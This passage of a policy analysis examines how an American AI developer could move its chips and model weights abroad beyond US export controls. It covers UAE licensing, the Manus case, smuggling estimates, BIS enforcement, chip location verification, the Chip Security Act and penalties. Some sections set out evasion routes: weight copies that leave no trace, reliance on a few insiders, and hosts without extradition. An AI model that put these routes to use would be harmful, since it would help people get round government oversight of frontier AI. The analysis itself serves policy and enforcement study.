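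The tests depend on where a company is headquartered, not where it is incorporated. If the Abu Dhabi holding company had no staff and its directors ran it from California, BIS might decide that the ultimate parent was still in the United States. That would help the group buy chips, because the export rules treat American companies better than most others. The group would have other reasons to leave, such as avoiding American courts or AI laws. A careful group would therefore buy its chips before changing its parent.

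A new parent makes no difference to the weights at present, because they have no entry on the control list.

### Which rules follow the chips and the staff

Chips stay subject to American rules after they leave the United States. A group would therefore need a license to ship its servers from Norway to Saudi Arabia. If it had received chips in Malaysia under the exclusion for American companies, it would also need a license to sell them to a Malaysian firm.

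It is less clear that changing the parent company requires a license. The servers have not moved, and the same subsidiary still runs them for the same purpose, so there is arguably no new user or use. BIS would have a stronger case for requiring one if the new parent's own staff took over the data center.

The limits on US persons' weapons and military-intelligence work would still apply to a developer's American researchers in Abu Dhabi. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS removed one of these limits for the UAE, the restriction on Americans' support for missile work. None of the remaining limits covers ordinary work on a commercial model. The developer's American subsidiary could also still easily receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic in June 2026.

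### How computing power moved to the Gulf

In May 2025, the United States and the Emirates agreed on a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, would lead a consortium with American partners. G42 said it would build the main cluster, Stargate UAE, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

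Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the agreement allowed for 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42. That would leave 400,000 a year for other companies.

The licenses came slowly. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* reported in October 2025 that the first licenses under the agreement covered several billion dollars' worth of chips, all for American customers such as Oracle. A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, had each been approved to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

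The Commerce Department said those approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with BIS monitoring compliance (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Al Otaiba, promised a new "Gold Standard" for securing models, chips and data. Neither description lists what a site has to do, so outsiders cannot compare these conditions with the detailed ones in the January 2025 rule.

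Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says Humain received at least some chips in December 2025 and that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026. The ambassador said the first chips under the agreement arrived in the Emirates in May 2026.

By December 2026, two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete and the site was entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reported the same milestone in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data center, so the two buildings could hold about 70,000. Nobody appears to have published how many chips are there now.

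War with Iran has made the Gulf a riskier place for a cluster. Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in March 2026 and were still down in July. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Emirates decided to spread the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity over smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. A group with only one valuable cluster might prefer to put it in Norway.

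Time is another obstacle. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center in the Emirates took about 22 months on average, according to Just Security. A group that wanted to leave sooner would have to rent or take over an existing site.

### The companies that need no license in the Emirates

Until July 2026, even American companies needed a license to send advanced chips to the Emirates. BIS then took the country out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and moved it into A:5, which consists mainly of close American allies. It kept the license requirement for chips but exempted the recipients on a new list:

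- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anthropic is not on the list. BIS's November 2026 restrictions appear to have left the list in place.

OpenAI can therefore send any number of chips to its own subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a license. The 7 percent limit of January 2025 no longer applies, and no comparable limit stops the leaders of a listed company from moving most of its new chips there, if they can find buildings, electricity and suppliers.

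Just Security says the new arrangement also drops the security conditions the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments to G42. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the end-use rules still apply. They now include the restriction on supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so BIS has restored part of the control it gave up in July.

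A developer that is not on the list can apply for a license or ask BIS to add it. The commerce secretary has 30 days from the request to decide whether to add the developer, and must consult the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can object to an ordinary license, have no formal role in that decision.

The list also raises the question of what makes a company American. G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, and BIS says G42 will have to apply again if it has not become a US company by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that it will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". If G42 meets that promise on paper while the same people run it from Abu Dhabi, BIS will have accepted formal ownership as enough to make a company American. An American developer that moved its managers abroad could later argue for the same treatment.

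If OpenAI instead put an Emirati parent company above itself, its position would be less clear, because the list names OpenAI and covers its subsidiaries, but not a parent. OpenAI's Abu Dhabi subsidiary could arguably keep receiving chips as long as OpenAI kept its own headquarters in the United States, though BIS could remove OpenAI from the list. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A minority investment of that kind would not raise this problem, since it would not normally give OpenAI a new parent.

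### What Washington can do once the chips are running

Washington's strongest remaining power is its ability to block future chip deliveries. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is about 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit operations as the H100, released in 2022, so a group that could not replace its chips would fall behind its competitors within a few years. It would also need spare parts and software updates in the meantime. But it could keep running its existing model, and it might need only a few years.

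BIS has more power over chips obtained illegally, because the regulations also forbid knowingly using or servicing them. BIS has been reluctant to use that power, as its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies showed. A group that had bought its chips lawfully would face even less risk of enforcement.

The American operators may matter more than the hardware. If OpenAI or Oracle runs an overseas cluster from the United States, U.S. officials can give orders to people in California or Texas. Officials would lose that advantage if the managers and engineers moved to Abu Dhabi, or if an Emirati company took over the site.

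Washington can also pressure the host government. In its November 2026 rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It could also put companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. But BIS wrote this threat with Chinese customers in mind. A host that sheltered an American developer whose chips and weights had arrived lawfully would not be tolerating evasion.

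A Just Security article argues that the July rule gave away much of Washington's influence in the Gulf for little in return. It also notes that an Emirati official had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. Whatever the reason for the rule, the U.S. government can now attach conditions to fewer licenses in the Emirates.

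### Manus: leaving China for Singapore

China has already tried to stop an AI company that had left the country. The company made Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks, such as researching and writing a report. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version. A Singapore company followed in about 2023, and in mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

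On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal that press reports valued at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that Meta promised Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

China's commerce ministry said in January that it would assess the Meta-Manus deal under several sets of rules, including those on export controls and technology exports. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were considering whether Manus's move to Singapore had itself required an export license. They never announced an answer. Chambers found no public evidence that China's list of controlled technology covered Manus. The relevant entry includes speech recognition and AI interfaces, but only those designed for Chinese and the languages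 of China's minorities.

Beijing used a different law. On April 27, 2026, the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. It gave no reasons, and the law does not allow an appeal. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as probably the first publicly reported ban of its kind in China's AI sector.

Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, but the order referred to the "Manus project". Chambers takes this to mean that officials looked at the technology and the team as well as the Singaporean company's shares. The research had begun in China, and in early 2025 the founder still held 28 percent of the Beijing company. On this view, reincorporation could not remove the business's connection to China.

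Meta complied, cutting off Manus's access to Meta's data and telling staff to wind down their use of the product, while Manus's founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). By September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

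Beijing had power over people as well as companies. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials called the two founders to Beijing in March and then prevented them from leaving China. The Wall Street Journal described the travel restriction as advice rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Beijing also had leverage over Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

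The case is good evidence that a government can block the sale of a company that has already moved abroad, but weaker evidence that it can stop the move. Manus had operated from Singapore for about half a year before the sale, and the published order did not require it to move back. A group that kept its technology, instead of selling it to a large company with interests in China, would have given Beijing fewer chances to intervene.

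The United States has a similar law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review deals that give foreigners control of an American business, and the president can block them. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the app Musical.ly, which became part of TikTok, and CFIUS examined the purchase nearly three years after the deal. Congress later required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market, and in early 2026 ByteDance's stake fell below 20 percent.

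CFIUS could therefore hinder a developer's sale to an Emirati fund. It would probably have less to review if the same American owners merely put their shares into a Dubai holding company. American officials also cannot normally keep executives in the country without a criminal case or a court order, so founders who had already left for Dubai could stay there.

### Export controls in the host country

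A group that had settled in Germany, Britain or Japan might later want to move its model again. All three countries require licenses to export goods and technology with military uses, but none appears to include general-purpose model weights on its control list. EU exporters must also tell their government if they know that an unlisted item is meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The government can then require a license. A transfer from a German server to a civilian company in Dubai would not normally meet either condition.

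Controls on chips vary more. The EU added some advanced computing chips to its list in 2025, while Japan has focused on chipmaking machines. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send high-performance AI chips of US origin out of the country. The Emirates have their own trade controls on military, nuclear, missile and other sensitive goods, and BIS keeps an export control officer there. American reexport rules apply in addition to any local ones.

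Other governments rarely copy the American rules on particular users and uses. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) argues that even countries with matching control lists "generally have not imposed similar end-use or end-user controls". The SIA represents American chip companies, which would like weaker controls at home. The EU's rule on unlisted items is also a partial exception. But foreign export rules are even less likely than American ones to target an American company fleeing its own government.

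### How other countries reacted to the Anthropic order

The June 2026 order gave foreign governments a reason to want "sovereign AI", which a country can run without another country's permission. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) described the effect as global within days. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) gives examples. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

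Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements as responses to the order. The order can only have affected their timing and marketing, because nobody trains and releases such a model in a day. Singapore and the Emirates were already building national models on Qwen, so the order did not create the demand for alternatives, though it may have strengthened it.

This demand could make a departing American developer very welcome. A country that had spent years trying to build a competitive model could get a frontier model, along with the people who made it, by offering the developer a data center.

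### Whether a host could shelter the group

A host country would have to weigh that offer against its supply of American chips. The Emirates might be risking up to 500,000 chips a year, as well as their defense relationship with Washington. If American officials demanded that the Emirati government close one small company's cluster, it would probably give in unless it expected the company's technology to be worth more than the chips.

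A host that already has chips loses less by refusing. If the campus's first two buildings were full, their 70,000 chips would match the 16-bit performance of roughly 175,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could complete a 10^26-operation training run in two to three weeks. The host could let the group use the cluster for a year or two before a ban on new chips hurt much.

Washington might also hesitate to make the demand. It relies on the Emirates for investment and help against Iran, and cutting off the country's chip supply would hurt Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI too. The threat would be more credible against a country with fewer American data centers.

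The group would depend on its host for electricity, physical protection and permission to stay. If the Emirati government defied Washington on the group's behalf, it could ask for a copy of the weights in return.

### Do controls drive companies away?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying technology to others weakens the American lead. The June order showed foreign customers that an American model could become unavailable overnight. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that banning foreigners from a model excludes much of the workforce that builds it, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American developers were born abroad.

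The OpenRouter figures show that many customers can switch easily, but most of that growth cannot be due to an order issued in June 2026. Many developers choose these models because they are cheap. OpenRouter's users can also choose a different model for each request, while a bank or hospital with a long contract may find it much harder to switch.

Developers have fewer places to go than their customers do, because the best chips are subject to American export rules wherever they are made. Even K2 Think, an Emirati model built on Qwen, runs on chips from the American company Cerebras. A developer that left because of export controls would still have to buy from suppliers that obey them. No major American AI developer appears to have moved its headquarters abroad since BIS began restricting AI chips in 2022.

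A relocated group's dependence on American chips could weaken with time. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Beijing tried to build demand for Chinese chips by discouraging Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200, even after Washington allowed some sales. If Chinese chips become good enough to export in large numbers, the group would have another supplier. For now, this dependence limits a group that still needs to train new models more than one that only wants to run its existing model.

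## How violations are detected and punished

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns most of what it knows about chips abroad from the companies that make, sell and install them. It has no comparable source for model weights, so it might learn of an illegal transfer only from the developer or someone who works there. The usual penalty, a fine, would also do least to deter people who had already decided to leave the country.

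### Where BIS gets its information

The first evidence of a violation is often the exporter's own paperwork. License files list the buyer, the site and the number of chips, and exporters have to report chips they ship to American companies in countries such as Malaysia. If the files list 50,000 chips at a site with enough electricity for 20,000, investigators have reason to ask about the difference.

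BIS also sends officials abroad for end-use checks, to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Suppliers sometimes make similar visits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions a broker's $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

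Tips can come from employees, competitors or suppliers. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who give BIS credible information about violations (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

BIS can fine companies itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, so cases sometimes move between the two. In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing on Nvidia chips, and the case later went to the Justice Department. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators and cited permission from the head of BIS. The Commerce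 Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Whether or not the report is accurate, the leaders of a large AI developer would probably also know which officials to contact about an investigation.

### Staff and money

BIS's enforcement unit has $122 million for the 2026 fiscal year, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. He said his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The budget request gave him reason to emphasize the shortage, but 299 positions is not many for an agency that enforces rules on everything from machine tools to missile parts.

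The unit has grown. It had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026), and there were 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). But Congress has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) less than it wanted. BIS requested $303 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2026 (BIS, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025), and Congress enacted $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). The request for 2027 is $450 million. It would pay for 290 more agents in the United States and 57 more people to generate leads and prosecute cases (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*).

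### How many chips reach China illegally

Smuggling estimates are the best evidence of how well BIS enforces the chip rules. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached its estimate by combining two methods. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, though it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number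 of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one handled, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI gave more weight to the first result when it combined the two.

The think tank CNAS (2025) had made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
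| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its market estimate. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also acknowledged at a December 2026 Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

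Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also uncover the earlier shipments. Such detection helps less against a group that needs only one large shipment than against a network that has to keep smuggling chips, since the group's chips may be running by the time anyone finds out.

### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

Companies paid the largest fines for selling chipmaking tools and software, while most AI chip cases are criminal prosecutions of individuals and small firms.

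| Case | What officials alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List | $252 million settlement, February 2026 |
| Cadence Design Systems | Illegal exports of chip design software to listed companies | $95 million penalty |
| Bosch | Diversion of microelectronics and automotive software to a listed company | $36 million settlement |
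| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Supermicro employees | Diversion of $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which reached China | Criminal charges |
| Megaspeed | Diversion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China | Indictment of an electronics executive, unsealed in December 2026 |

Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress about arrests and indictments in Florida over AI chips. BIS imposed $324 million in fines in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, according to Kessler.

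The Megaspeed case shows that counting physical chips can expose possible diversion. Reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have cost about $1.7 billion. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers on Megaspeed's behalf. No court has yet tested that charge.

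Lawmakers and some states have asked whether Nvidia itself broke the rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would charge anyone at the company who had committed a crime, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower" (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*).

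No public export control case appears to concern model weights, or an American company that moved its own chips to a friendly country.

### Why weights are harder to track

A large shipment of chips leaves invoices and freight records, and investigators could question the seller, the freight company and the local electricity supplier about it years later. Copying model weights creates no invoice and uses almost no power, so the only evidence may be an entry in the developer's own logs, which BIS does not receive.

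The logs may not look suspicious either. A developer that runs its model in 20 data centers copies the weights to all of them whenever it releases a new version. If its leaders approve one more copy, for a new site in Dubai, the security staff will see an authorized transfer much like the others. They might not know about a license requirement, particularly if it came in a confidential letter to the chief executive.

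The developer would be unlikely to report this kind of transfer. Under the present rules, there would normally be no violation to report. If BIS had required a license, the company could disclose the violation voluntarily and expect a smaller penalty, but the people who had ordered the transfer would decide whether to disclose it. BIS would have to rely on a tip from an engineer, a company lawyer or a cloud provider.

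An insider's theft is different because the developer is the victim. The developer would probably report the theft once it noticed, because it would want the FBI to find the thief and, if possible, the copies, but noticing can take a long time. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. He had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. Model weights are much larger than the documents he took, so their transfer would be easier to spot, but it could finish in minutes.

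Even without export law, prosecutors could charge the thief with trade secret theft, which carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Trade secret laws would not help against leaders acting in the company's name, because the company owns the secrets.

Investigators might still find the weights through the hardware that runs them. Renting 50,000 chips would attract attention, but a large model can run on two servers, which would not attract the same notice. This method would therefore catch large-scale use but miss a small group keeping the file for later.

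### How a chip's location can be checked

Once a chip has left the United States, BIS normally relies on buyers' word and occasional visits to know where it is. Location verification would let officials check remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method, which uses "landmark" servers in known places:

1. A landmark server sends a signal, or ping, to the chip.
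2. The chip replies with a message that proves its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometers away. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. Singapore is only about 300 kilometers away, so this reply alone wouldn't show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Singapore.

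A fast reply shows that a chip is near a server, but a slow one does not prove that the chip has gone to China, because a busy network can also delay the signal. Officials would treat missing or slow replies as a reason to inspect the site.

The method is much less precise than GPS, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes it as precise enough for export enforcement and harder to fool than GPS. GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and says Nvidia would only have to update its chips' built-in software. Alphabet reportedly already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

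Estimates of the cost differ. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". CSET also wants physical inspections and a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. It concludes that the system would produce useful leads, but that advocates have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

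### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location check for advanced chips that leave the country (an early text is in AGORA's *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip.

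Inspections or statements from the companies could satisfy the bill instead of a ping, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Senators had put it in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill in July, despite opposition from technology companies (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported the next day that Scott's was the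 last approval the sponsors needed. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the details could still change.

Chipmakers' claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

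Another objection is that attackers could exploit the tracking feature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that this could weaken the systems of American allies too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other feature that interferes with how the chip works. That answers the fear that Washington could turn off a customer's chips, but any added software can still have flaws for attackers to exploit.

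Rehman, who writes that she has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" inspections, and she argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as they do in nuclear inspections.

Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it or why, which is the most relevant criticism for a group moving abroad. If an American developer installed chips in Abu Dhabi with BIS's approval, the chips would pass every check. The system would alert officials if the developer later moved them to an unapproved country, but officials could not turn them off because the bill does not require a kill switch.

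### The penalties

BIS can impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The $252 million settlement with Applied Materials was the legal maximum, which implies illegal exports worth about $126 million. Peters told Congress that these limits are too low to deter violations.

The criminal penalty for willfully breaking export control rules is up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

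**Denial of export privileges.** A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in exports under BIS's rules, and bars everyone else from supplying them with items those rules cover. An order issued after a conviction can last up to ten years. BIS can also issue a temporary order without a hearing, for up to 180 days at a time, if it shows the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation.

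BIS and other departments can add a company that an American developer has set up abroad to the Entity List without proving that the company broke the law.

BIS normally has five years to bring a case. Peters has supported extending that to ten, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*.

### What would deter a group that wants to leave

The law's formula for fines suits chips better than weights. If a developer shipped $1.7 billion worth of chips (50,000 of them) without a required license, BIS could fine it up to twice that, or $3.4 billion. If the developer copied its weights to its own servers abroad, there would be no sale price on which to base the fine. BIS might value the weights at what the model cost to train, but the developer could argue that the maximum fine was $374,000.

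Even the larger fine looks less severe when detection is unlikely. Suppose BIS detects a quarter of illegal shipments, in line with Epoch AI's central assumption, and always imposes the maximum fine of twice the shipment's value. Averaged over all illegal shipments, the fine is then half the value of the chips. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so a smuggler could cover that average fine from the markup. This calculation leaves out prison and the cost of losing seized goods, but it supports Peters' complaint.

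A group that wanted lasting power would weigh the fine against that power, not against a resale profit. If its leaders expected their AI to make them richer or more powerful than any government, they would pay $3.4 billion as a cost of moving. If they expected to gain influence over the American government, they might also hope for a presidential pardon.

The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent for people who plan to stay in or visit the United States than for those who never intend to return. The United States has no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates. It has treaties with Norway and Malaysia, but their courts would normally ask whether the conduct was also a crime under local law. American authorities could still seize the leaders' property in the United States and have them arrested if they traveled to a country that would extradite them.

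Losing access to new chips may hurt a company more than any fine. A fined company can keep buying from Nvidia, but under a denial order it cannot lawfully get new chips, spare parts or most American software from anyone, including suppliers in Taiwan. The order would matter less to a group that only wanted to keep running its existing model. BIS could also issue the order only if a violation had occurred or was imminent, so it could not use one to stop a move that complied with current rules.

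The penalties may deter the leaders less than the people whose help they need. Engineers with families in California, a chip supplier with American customers and a cloud company with government contracts all have a lot to lose, and most would gain little from the plan. If the move was illegal, a leader who needed 200 engineers to run a cluster in Abu Dhabi would have to persuade many of them to risk prison, whereas copying a file might take only two or three people.
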